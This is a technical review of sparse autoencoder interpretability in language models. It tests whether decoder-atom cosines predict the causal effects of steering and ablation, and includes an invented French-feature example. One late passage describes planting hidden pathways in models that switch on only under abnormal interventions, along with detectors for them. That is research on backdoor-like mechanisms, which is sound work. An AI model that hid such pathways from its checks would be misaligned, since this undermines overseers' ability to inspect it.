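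Another common check is how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. They found that this check ranks texts in the wrong order, because the model predicts recycled phrases more easily than a genuine change of style. The average negative log-probability per token of the contemplative answers was 6.8 times that of normal text. For the single candidate from the screen it was only 1.3 times normal, although the text was isolated words separated by commas. They recommend measuring lexical diversity against unsteered answers to the same prompts, but they have not calibrated their threshold for intact wording against human judgement.

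### Suppressing three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The pairwise cosines between the three atoms are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. Answers to practical prompts stayed readable after subtracting 500 units of any one atom. After subtracting 500 units of all three, a tomato soup recipe kept its layout but was full of invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and an explanation of a car engine repeated "high-pressure".

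The joint push is nearly twice as long as each single one. For three atoms of length 1, the length of the sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.02+0.24+0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint suppression therefore moves the activations by about 955 units. To control for this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions at a strength of −1,000, which changed the activation vector's length and angle by almost the same amount as joint suppression did. A detector for placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 completions under joint suppression (9.7%, 95% interval 4.8–18.7%) and 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%, 95% interval 0.11–0.54%). Five other sets of three features, matched for size, gave no placeholders in 360 completions.

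This shows that the direction of the push matters as well as its size, but it doesn't show that random pushes are harmless. The repetition detector flagged 8.5% of the random-direction completions and 4.2% of the joint-suppression ones, while the five other sets ranged from 8.3% to 54.2%. The placeholder detector also searches for codes of the form "Vc. 100+", which come from the soup recipe. It was probably written with that output in mind, so it is biased towards detecting the damage that joint suppression causes.

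This objection doesn't apply to Gemma, where the comparison uses the general repetition detector. Adding three of Gemma's features together damaged 58.3% of answers to practical prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features together damaged 20.8% of answers, suppressing one feature at the same size damaged 12.5%, and random directions damaged none. Each feature condition had only 24 answers, so the size of the intervention alone may explain most of the difference between one feature and three.

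Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen features can substitute for one another and are jointly necessary for meaningful content. A simple function behaves this way. If the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both entries are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 brings it to 0. For a smooth output with second-derivative matrix $H$, adding $\alpha$ of one atom and $\beta$ of another changes the output by the sum of their separate effects plus approximately

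$$\alpha\beta\; u_j^{\top} H\, u_k$$

Testing one feature at a time never measures this term. The cosine between the atoms does not reveal it either, because $H$ comes from the later layers.

The evidence for necessity is weaker than the evidence for an interaction. The suppression subtracts a fixed amount whether or not a feature is active, whereas ablation removes only what is there. The three features were chosen because they fired more on introspective prompts than on practical ones, so they may have been barely active on a soup recipe. The damage may come from pushing the activations to values they never normally take.

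### The same ablation in many contexts

An atom's effect can vary with the text even when its strength is natural and every other feature is unchanged. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs at layer 12 with about 65,000 features each. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active and ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. The difference between the two sets of logits for context $i$ is a vector, $\Delta_i$.

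Each ablation moves the reconstruction along the same line, that of $u_j$, but the Jacobian $J(x)$ can turn this shift into a different change in the logits in each context. Hoang and colleagues scaled each $\Delta_i$ to length 1, written $v_i$, and averaged the cosines over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

If this average is at least 0.80, the feature has a single consistent direction of effect, which they call a ray. Otherwise they test whether the effects lie at both ends of one axis, form a few separate clusters or stay within a small number of dimensions. If the effects fit none of these patterns and spread over many dimensions, the method classes them as diffuse.

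They studied features from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, applying an invented rule or translating a word, and from tasks that depend on stored facts about which country a city is in. They counted a feature once for each prompt-based task in which it qualified, and the table gives totals across the three SAEs.

| Shape of the effects | Prompt-based tasks | City–country facts |
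|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Both ends of one axis | 0 | 14 |
| Several separate directions | 0 | 12 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 2,589 |
| No shape supported | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only 1.3% of the features for prompt-based tasks and 0.2% of those for facts therefore had a single direction. The total for facts excludes another 8,750 features that had too few usable contexts. In both groups, more than half of the features fitted no category, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to these uncategorised features.

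Ablating nine of the features from the prompt-based tasks in one SAE still cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits must change with the prompt.

The criterion for a ray is strict, however. Suppose every $v_i$ combines a shared part with a part specific to its context, and the context-specific parts are perpendicular to one another. Then $C_{\text{ray}}$ equals the share of squared length in the shared part, so a feature passes only if that share is at least 80%. If ablation always lowered the logit for "France" and this accounted for half of the squared length, the score would be 0.5 and the feature would fail, even though its effect on "France" was consistent.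 The rarity of rays is therefore evidence against one fixed effect on the whole vocabulary, but a feature may still have a reliable effect on a particular word.

An atom's effects can vary in this way even if it matches its concept direction well. If $u_j$ equalled $c$ exactly, adding either one at the same strength and in the same context would have the same result. But that result would still vary with strength and context, so even a cosine of 1 would not establish that the atom produces the labelled concept. That claim needs to specify the strength, the contexts and which other features the intervention changes.

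## Where decoder geometry does predict causal effect

Decoder geometry can be good evidence of a feature's causal effect, though it isn't proof. In several experiments, features chosen by the direction of their decoder atoms were far more likely to have an effect than other candidates. In two image models, a rule based on two cosines correctly predicted more than 96% of ablation comparisons.

### Links between adjacent layers

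Features in one layer affect features in the next, and looking for these links by comparing atoms takes little compute. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) matched each residual-stream feature in Gemma-2-2B with the features at earlier points in the computation whose atoms were closest to its own in direction. Removing the closest match switched the later feature off more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest.

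Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how many real links such matching finds. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The first reads the residual stream after layer 7, the second the output of layer 8's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the third the residual stream after layer 8. A candidate link combines a feature from each SAE: a state feature that is already present, an update feature that the MLP adds, and a target feature that may result. From 20 million tokens of text, Droste and colleagues kept 262,735 candidates whose features were active together often enough to test.

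For each candidate, they took tokens on which both the state and the update feature were active. They subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output and encoded the changed residual stream with the third SAE. If $z_t$ is the target feature's activation before the ablation, $\tilde z_t$ its activation afterwards and $\sigma_t$ its standard deviation, the effect is

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t]}{\sigma_t}$$

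A link counts as strong if $A$ is at least 2 in either direction. By this standard 38,125 candidates, or 14.5%, were strong.

The table shows how well the cosine between the update atom and the target atom identifies strong links. Precision is the share of candidates selected by cosine that are strong, and recall is the share of all strong links that are selected.

| Candidates selected | Number | Strong | Precision | Recall |
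|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update–target cosine of at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Update–target cosine of at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

A cosine of at least 0.7 therefore makes a strong link almost five times as likely, but the test misses about 94% of strong links. A test that also accepts a cosine of at least 0.7 between the state and target atoms still misses 88.0%. Lowering the threshold for both cosines to 0.4 reduces the share missed to 62.1%.

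The 70.2% applies only to features already known to fire on the same tokens. Two atoms taken straight from the dictionaries could have the same cosine similarity even if their features never fire together, so an unfiltered search would probably have lower precision.

### Why cosine finds some links and misses most

This experiment suits geometry because nothing happens between the ablation and the measurement except the SAE's own encoding. Removing update feature $j$ changes the target's encoder output by

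$$-z_j\,(w_t\cdot u_j)$$

where $w_t$ is the target's encoder vector. Only the TopK rule then stands between this change and the target's activation. If $w_t$ points roughly along the target's atom, the cosine between the two atoms measures how much the target responds to each unit of the update feature. In most of the earlier experiments, by contrast, the change had to pass through later layers, and Hoang and colleagues point out that decoder geometry does not determine what happens to it there.

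The same expression explains how a link can be strong despite a low cosine. Suppose the target's encoder vector equals its atom and both atoms have length 1. An update feature with an activation of 10 and a cosine of 0.15 contributes 1.5 to the target's encoder output. If the target's standard deviation is 0.5, removing that contribution can lower its activation by three standard deviations, a strong link. An update feature with a cosine of 0.8 but an activation of 0.5 contributes only 0.4, too little for a strong link. Droste and colleagues compared their ablations with cosines alone, so we don't know how many of the missed links the full product would predict.

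They instead attribute most of the low-cosine links to interactions, in which the state and update features jointly produce the target. Their ablation doesn't establish this, because it removes only the update feature and uses the state feature only to choose the tokens. Repeating the ablation on tokens where the state feature is inactive would show whether the link depends on the state feature. In a separate test, ablating the state feature strongly changed the update feature in 91.9% of the highest-ranked pairs, so state features influence what the MLP adds.

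Droste and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates. They found 12,139 strong links, of which 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7. Searching by cosine with that cutoff would have found the other 46.4%, compared with 12.0% in Pythia. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody knows how many strong links the untested candidates contain.

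In the Gemma check, update–target cosine, which uses the atom that the ablation removed, predicted strong links much better than state–target cosine. The 30,000 candidates with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the known strong links, compared with about 13% expected from a random 30,000. The top 30,000 by state–target cosine included 13.8%, barely better than chance.

### When the reference direction matters to the output

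These results suggest that an atom's cosine with a reference direction is a good guide to its causal effect on a behaviour only if that direction lies close enough to the behaviour's gradient. This is because the atom's first-order effect depends on its overlap with the gradient. A direction chosen because changing it changes the behaviour is more likely to lie close to the gradient than one chosen because it separates two sets of prompts.

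Even with a good reference direction, cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly each feature fires or what the part of its decoder atom outside that direction does. We should therefore expect it to be better at ranking candidate features than at confirming the causal effect of any one of them.

The toy model fits this reading. Each output responds to $h$ along exactly the ground-truth direction that Bal compared with the atoms, and cosine correlated well with ablation specificity in the good SAE. The truth experiment in Gemma also fits. The truth direction clearly mattered to the answers, and ablating the 16 features nearest to it changed far more answers than ablating random features. But it changed only about a third as many as ablating a set whose selection took firing strength into account.

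### Directions found by intervention

A closer test starts from directions that researchers found by intervening on the model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small subspace, meaning a set of directions and their combinations. It swaps activations in the subspace between prompts and adjusts the subspace until the swaps change the model's answers as intended. For example, replacing the activations for Paris in that subspace with those for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan.

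*Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether a few SAE features can do the same job. Its method searches for a small set of features that reproduces the effect of the DAS swaps, and scores the set by how much of the original effect survives. The paper then predicts this score from two properties of the decoder, both available before the search. One is the cosine between the DAS subspace and the subspace spanned by the top-ranked atoms. The other is the stable rank, a standard measure of how many directions a matrix $D$ effectively covers:

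$$\frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2}$$

The singular values of $D$ are its strengths along perpendicular directions. Its stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Ten perpendicular atoms of equal length have a stable rank of 10, while ten identical atoms have a stable rank of 1.

Across combinations of model, location and SAE in the Gemma and Qwen families, these two numbers predicted recovery with a leave-one-out $R^2$ of 0.89 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.95), where the prediction for each combination used only the others. When the test left out a whole model at a time, $R^2$ was still 0.80. Model size alone gave an $R^2$ of −2.00, meaning its total squared error was three times that of always guessing the average.

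This strongly supports the condition, because the analysis included only subspaces that had worked under intervention. But each prediction is about a location in a model, not an individual feature. It indicates whether some small set of atoms can reproduce the effect, which could be true even if none of the features has a sensible label.

The paper's controls show this problem. On RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one fact about an entity while preserving others, random sets of features could recover the effect as well as the selected ones. On multiple-choice questions, the selected features did better than the controls at some locations. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, a companion paper, warns that high recovery alone is not evidence of meaningful feature selection. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues froze SAEs' atoms at random directions and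 trained only the rest of each SAE. These SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, competitive with fully trained ones. A search over many directions can evidently produce a useful intervention from atoms that are not individually meaningful.

### Reading a number and changing a personality

An informal forum study from 2026 compared features that track an instruction in the prompt with features aligned to a direction that produces the instructed behavior. It used Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, fine-tuned for the study to take on a personality given as numbers in the prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some SAE features tracked the neuroticism number with correlations of around 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

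The author then computed a difference of means between prompts written in a highly neurotic style and calmer ones. Adding this direction did make the model's answers more neurotic. When the author ranked the SAE's features by alignment with this direction, the median rank was 7,695 for the number-reading features and 70 for features that distinguished neurotic from calm text.

The number readers ranked low and had weak effects, so their ranks were a good reason not to use them. The other group's high ranks are less informative because that group and the steering direction both came from contrasts between neurotic and calm text. They would have been close even if the direction had done nothing. The study also gives no steering results for the individual features in that group.

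Alignment did not predict how strongly combinations of features steered, either. The author rebuilt the direction from its largest SAE components and measured how fast neuroticism rose with steering strength:

| Features in the reconstruction | Increase in measured neuroticism per unit of strength |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 2.08 |
| 128 | 1.09 |

The 128-feature version had a cosine of 0.81 with the original direction, but the 32-feature version steered almost twice as strongly. The extra 96 features may have improved the geometric match while counteracting the steering effect. This result covers only one trait in one model. A similar test of refusal came out differently, as 13 of the 32 features that best detected harmful prompts were also among the 32 most aligned with a direction that controlled refusal.

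*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives a small supporting example from Gemma-2-9B. It starts from a layer-28 feature known to have a strong steering effect and finds the most similar atoms in other layers. Atoms farther from layer 28 tended to have both lower cosine similarity to the original and weaker steering effects. Adding the original atom to earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28, so the substitutes' weaker effects in those layers probably came from their poorer match rather than from the change of layer.

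### Crowded atoms are cheaper to steer

Geometry can also be informative without a concept direction. *Look Before You Steer* measures how crowded an atom is by its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. It measures how hard a feature is to steer by the smallest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

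In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and cost was −0.546 over the 73 features that reached this threshold, so crowded atoms usually needed less steering. The relationship varied considerably elsewhere:

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation of crowding with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
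| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 |

Crowding helped rank the features but barely predicted the strength each one needed. In the four Gemma settings where at least 73% of the features reached the threshold, a regression on crowding and two other statistics had a cross-validated $R^2$ between −0.005 and 0.068. At layer 36 of the 9B model, where only 54% reached the threshold, $R^2$ was −0.698. Part of the reason is that the experiment tested only eight positive strengths, and most features in the smaller model needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

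The researchers had also filtered the features by causal effect before considering geometry. They first chose features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's output when steered. The correlations therefore cover only features that already had some effect, and don't show that crowding can find such features in a whole dictionary.

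In Qwen, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be the more crowded ones, so the correlation over all 113 features had the wrong sign (+0.275). A rule learned on Gemma would have favoured the features most likely to fail in Qwen.

*Look Before You Steer* suggests that pushing along one atom also recruits its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. But this refusal direction was the average of the selected atoms, so atoms with many close neighbours would tend to lie near it anyway. The later layers also don't use the SAE, so they receive the same push whatever other atoms the dictionary contains. Atoms may instead crowd together in parts of the space to which the later layers are sensitive.

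Decoder geometry can partly predict the side effects of steering, but how well it does so varies by model. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2-small, steering with more crowded features tended to change more of these later features (correlation 0.466). Predictions from geometry alone correlated with the measured counts at 0.540 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.512 in GPT-2-small, but only 0.329 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.087 in Pythia-70M.

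Duan then used geometry to pick GPT-2 features that should steer cleanly and tested them on new text. These features had more consistent effects across contexts than features predicted to steer badly (0.610 against 0.538, where 1 is perfect consistency). They also disturbed about 13% fewer later features for the same size of effect. In Gemma, selecting features by geometry did not significantly improve either measure. The most informative statistic also differed between models, so each model needs its own calibration.

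### Carrying an ablation from one SAE to another

The most accurate geometric predictions come from comparing whole features, including their encoder vectors. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an image and text model similar to CLIP, with five SAEs per setting that differed only in random seed. Li paired the features of any two SAEs one to one by decoder cosine, ablated a feature and its partner separately, and compared the resulting changes in the image encoder's output. An ablation counted as carrying over if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

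Li's cosine rule predicts that an ablation will carry over if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. These thresholds came from a separate setting, so the results below are a fair test of the rule. The precision and recall are calculated from Li's counts.

| Setting | Ablations that carried over, of 2,560 | Precision of the rule | Recall of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
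| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 98.4% | 82.6% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size SAEs | 1,790 (70%) | 99.1% | 96.0% |

Two features with the same encoder and the same decoder atom add the same vector on the same inputs, so the later layers must respond identically. High cosine similarity between both the encoders and the atoms is therefore nearly enough to establish that two features have the same effect, even though nobody chose the reference atoms for their effect. It doesn't show what that effect is, but if an ablation has already established what one feature does, that finding can be applied to a matching feature in another SAE.

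This depends on the encoder. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every atom the same but moved the encoder vectors and biases to different features. All 640 resulting pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the ablations carried over. This agrees with the factorisation by Suvorikova and colleagues, in which only co-activation can differ when the atoms are identical.

Li obtained still better predictions by comparing what the two features add at the layer where the ablation takes place. With atoms of length 1, the relative squared difference is

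$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the co-activation and $r$ is the second feature's overall activation strength divided by the first's. The smallest possible value, at $r = c\rho$, is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. To get below the limit of 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine under 0.87 therefore always fails this test, while a pair at 0.90 passes only if its co-activation is at least 0.96.

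This rule made 23 to 34 errors per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosine rule. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors on new images and on a second sample of features. It requires activations but doesn't require running the later layers. One error persisted on a further set of images. In that case, the two features differed by only 0.178 at the layer itself but by 0.451 at the output, so the later layers had amplified the difference.

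### Effective directions far from the labelled features

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the condition. Shukla took steering vectors from four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B and looked for the SAE features labelled with the same concepts, using 950 concepts in all. If a direction's effect made geometry reliable, the labelled feature should often be among a vector's 20 largest SAE components. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly above chance for any method or layer. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

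These vectors meet the condition because training selected them for their effect. The step from an effective direction to a feature's label failed. The labelled features may have little influence on the behaviour, as is true of many features labelled from their activations, or they may influence it through a different direction from the one that training found. Many directions can change the same output, so a low cosine with one of them does not show that a feature has no effect. The result does not show whether the atoms nearest to the trained vectors would steer well, and testing that would require steering with those atoms, whatever their labels.

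## How to test whether a matched feature is causal

Researchers can test a matched feature in five steps, starting with the least demanding. The first four follow Bal's recommended order. The fifth, joint ablation, tests for interactions between features, which Bal's audit does not cover.

| Step | Cost | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine | One matrix multiplication on the weights | The atom points towards the concept direction | Whether the feature fires and what its atom does |
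| Firing fraction | One model run per input, which covers every feature | The feature detects the concept | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Ablation | One more run per input and feature | The behaviour depends on the feature | Whether adding the atom produces the behaviour |
| Steering | One generated text per prompt, strength and direction | Adding the atom produces the behaviour | Whether the model normally produces it this way |
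| Joint ablation | One run per input and set of features | The behaviour depends on the group | What each member contributes |

A fictional example with invented numbers shows how one feature can pass some steps and fail others. A researcher wants to find a feature for French text in an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on a language model's 768-dimensional activations. The concept direction $c$ is the mean activation on French passages minus the mean activation on English passages, scaled to length 1.

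### Signed cosine, runners-up and shared atoms

The researcher computes the signed cosine between $c$ and every atom, keeps the few nearest atoms, and records any other concepts that those atoms match best.

| Invented feature | Signed cosine with French | Other concepts it matches best |
|---|---|---|
| 880 | −0.66 | English |
| 512 | 0.62 | Spanish |
| 2,907 | 0.57 | None |
| 14,033 | 0.41 | None |
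| 6,120 | 0.38 | None |

Unsigned cosine would have picked feature 880, whose atom points away from French. The signed match is feature 512, whose cosine passes a threshold of 0.5 and is far above the chance level of about 0.17 for a dictionary of this size. The table also shows that feature 2,907 is almost as close, so the SAE may have split French across several features. Feature 512 is also the best match for Spanish, so the later tests need Spanish passages among the controls.

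### Firing with and without the concept

The firing fraction needs new passages, because the old ones helped to choose the match. For $N$ passages with tokens $t$, it is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_t z_j(x_{n,t}) > \varepsilon\Big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. The maximum over tokens catches a feature that fires early in a passage and is silent at the end.

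Feature 512 fires on 372 of 400 French passages (93%), 1 of 300 English passages and 11 of 100 Spanish ones. That is 3% of the passages without French. Whether this is good enough for an alarm depends on how common French is. If a share $p$ of passages are French, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{p\,\phi_{\text{present}}}{p\,\phi_{\text{present}} + (1-p)\,\phi_{\text{absent}}}$$

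With $p = 0.01$ and the same mix of other passages, this is only 24%, so about three in four alarms would be false.

A small sample, such as Bal's eight prompts per concept, can make a feature look read-inert. If the feature never fires on $N$ independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on its true firing fraction is $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, which is 31% for eight inputs and 0.7% for 400.

A feature that fires very selectively need not have a large effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2-small's activations for prompts in which one person gives another an object and the model must name the recipient. Some features fired much more when a particular name was the answer than when the same name belonged to the giver. Across ten of these features, the ratio between the two activations correlated at −0.56 with the effect of ablation. With only ten features, the 95%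 interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11. The result therefore does not show that more selective features have smaller effects, but it gives no reason to rank features by selectivity.

### Ablation

For ablation, the researcher needs a measure $M$ of the behaviour. Here it is the logit margin by which the model prefers a French continuation to an English one. The average drop is

$$D_j = \mathbb{E}\big[M(x) - M(x - z_j u_j)\big]$$

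Specificity is this drop divided by the average absolute change in other behaviours, as in Bal's audit. It can be large even when the drop is tiny, so the researcher reports both.

On French passages, feature 512 has an average activation of 12 and the margin averages 4.0. Ablating the feature lowers the margin by 0.12 and changes the other behaviours by 0.05 on average, for a specificity of 2.4. As a control, the researcher ablates other active features whose removal shortens the activation vector by as much, and the margin falls by 0.01. Feature 512 has a real and fairly specific effect, but ablating it removes only 3% of the margin, and the model still continues in French on 399 of the 400 passages.

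### Steering at several strengths

The researcher next adds $\alpha u_j$ to the activations on English prompts. The values of $\alpha$ start at the feature's usual activation and are positive because the signed cosine is positive. As controls, the researcher also adds random directions of the same length and the concept direction itself.

| Strength | French text, atom of feature 512 | Readable text, atom of feature 512 | French text, concept direction | French text, random directions |
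|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 98% | 15% | 0% |
| 25 | 1% | 96% | 70% | 0% |
| 50 | 2% | 74% | 81% | 0% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% | 46% | 1% |

Feature 512 fails the causal test. The concept direction works well at this layer, so the failure comes from the atom rather than the choice of layer or prompts.

The first-order effects explain how an atom with a cosine of 0.62 can change the margin so little. One unit of $c$ raises the margin by 0.20, but one unit of the atom raises it by only 0.01. The atom's component along $c$ contributes $0.62 \times 0.20 = 0.124$, so the rest of the atom must contribute about −0.114, cancelling most of it. The atom's rate of 0.01 per unit also accounts for the ablation result, since $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$.

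### Joint ablation

If several features carry the same information, removing any one of them may change little. For a set $A$ of features, the interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

$$I(A) = D_A - \sum_{j\in A} D_j$$

The researcher ablates feature 512 together with the three runners-up that have positive cosines. Ablating the four features one at a time lowers the margin by 0.12, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.06, or 0.35 in total. Ablating them together lowers it by 1.90, so the interaction is 1.55. As a control, ablating random sets of four active features, chosen to change the activations by the same amount, lowers the margin by 0.20. The model therefore depends on the group for nearly half of its preference for French. Testing every subset of the four to find which members matter would take up to 15 ablations, and that number roughly doubles with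 each feature added.

Neighbouring atoms are a sensible place to look for such groups. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared two ways of choosing features for steering in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. The usual method takes the features with the highest activation-based scores. Their alternative takes some of those features and adds, at reduced strength, the features whose atoms are most similar to theirs. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% for one common score. The same change made almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B (73.77% against 73.79%).

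Joint ablation tests redundancy only if the features plausibly have the same function. Munigety ablated 15 name features at once, and GPT-2-small still got 98.4% of answers right, with the average margin falling from 3.71 to 3.33. This is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways. The ten most selective features each stand for a different name, so most of the 15 were probably irrelevant to any given prompt. Ablating the one relevant feature lowers the margin by about 0.7, from 3.7, which would rarely change the answer whether or not the model has redundant pathways.

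### Which claims survive

Feature 512 can still be used to monitor for French text, provided that some false alarms on Spanish are acceptable and the researcher sets the threshold for the expected share of French. Using it to predict what the model will write needs more evidence, because the model barely depends on this feature. Adding the atom does not make the model write French, so the researcher could steer with $c$ instead. The model relies on the group of four features to continue in French, but barely on feature 512 by itself.

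Munigety found a similar split between firing and causal effect when rewording the prompts. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…" became "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed…". The name features still fired strongly and separated the relevant prompts from the others perfectly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A researcher should therefore repeat both the firing test and the intervention on reworded inputs, because passing one is weak evidence of passing the other. Bal also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, since the results apply to a particular set of weights.

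### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can understate a feature's role because the rest of the network can compensate for its removal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that earlier work on large language models found backup components that do little until another component fails. Ablating several features together reveals redundancy within one SAE, but not compensation by later layers.

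To measure the reaction, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers at their original values. The change then reaches the output only through the residual stream, which gives a direct effect:

$$D_{\text{total}} = D_{\text{direct}} - \text{compensation}$$

If feature 512 had a direct effect of 0.30, later layers would be compensating for 0.18 of it, leaving the 0.12 measured above. But the direct effect is not the feature's "true" effect, because later layers react in a normal run, and the frozen run combines activations that would never occur together.

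### Activations the model never produces

Interventions can also create activation vectors unlike any that ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. An intervention that combines the first entry of $(1,0)$ with the second entry of $(0,1)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They measured such shifts in real models for three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

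The shift is harmless if it occurs in directions that have no effect on later layers. But if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on normal inputs, the intervention can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

Rejecting interventions that land far from normal activations works poorly as a safeguard. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt and activated only when an intervention pushed the activations beyond their normal range. Switching the pathway off showed which successful interventions had depended on it. They scored each safeguard by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation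 scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means the interventions that worked for the wrong reason were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens afterwards. It reruns the intervention with every later MLP neuron clamped to the range it shows in normal runs that give the same answer. If $M$ is the margin after the intervention and $M_\Pi$ the margin with clamping, the score is

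$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(M)\,(M - M_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median of } |M| \text{ on normal inputs}}$$

A high score means the answer depended on abnormal activity. The test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

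In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, with one kind of intervention that Liu and Chen had barred from using the model's main directions for the task. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary use, although the test doesn't detect abnormal combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

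### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a particularly clear way for an intervention to succeed by the wrong route. It concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation vector along a chosen unit direction $v$ with the corresponding part from another input $x'$:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (v\cdot x' - v\cdot x)\,v$$

Their toy network takes a number, stores it in three hidden units and outputs a weighted sum:

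$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second unit could change the output, but it is dormant because its value is always zero.

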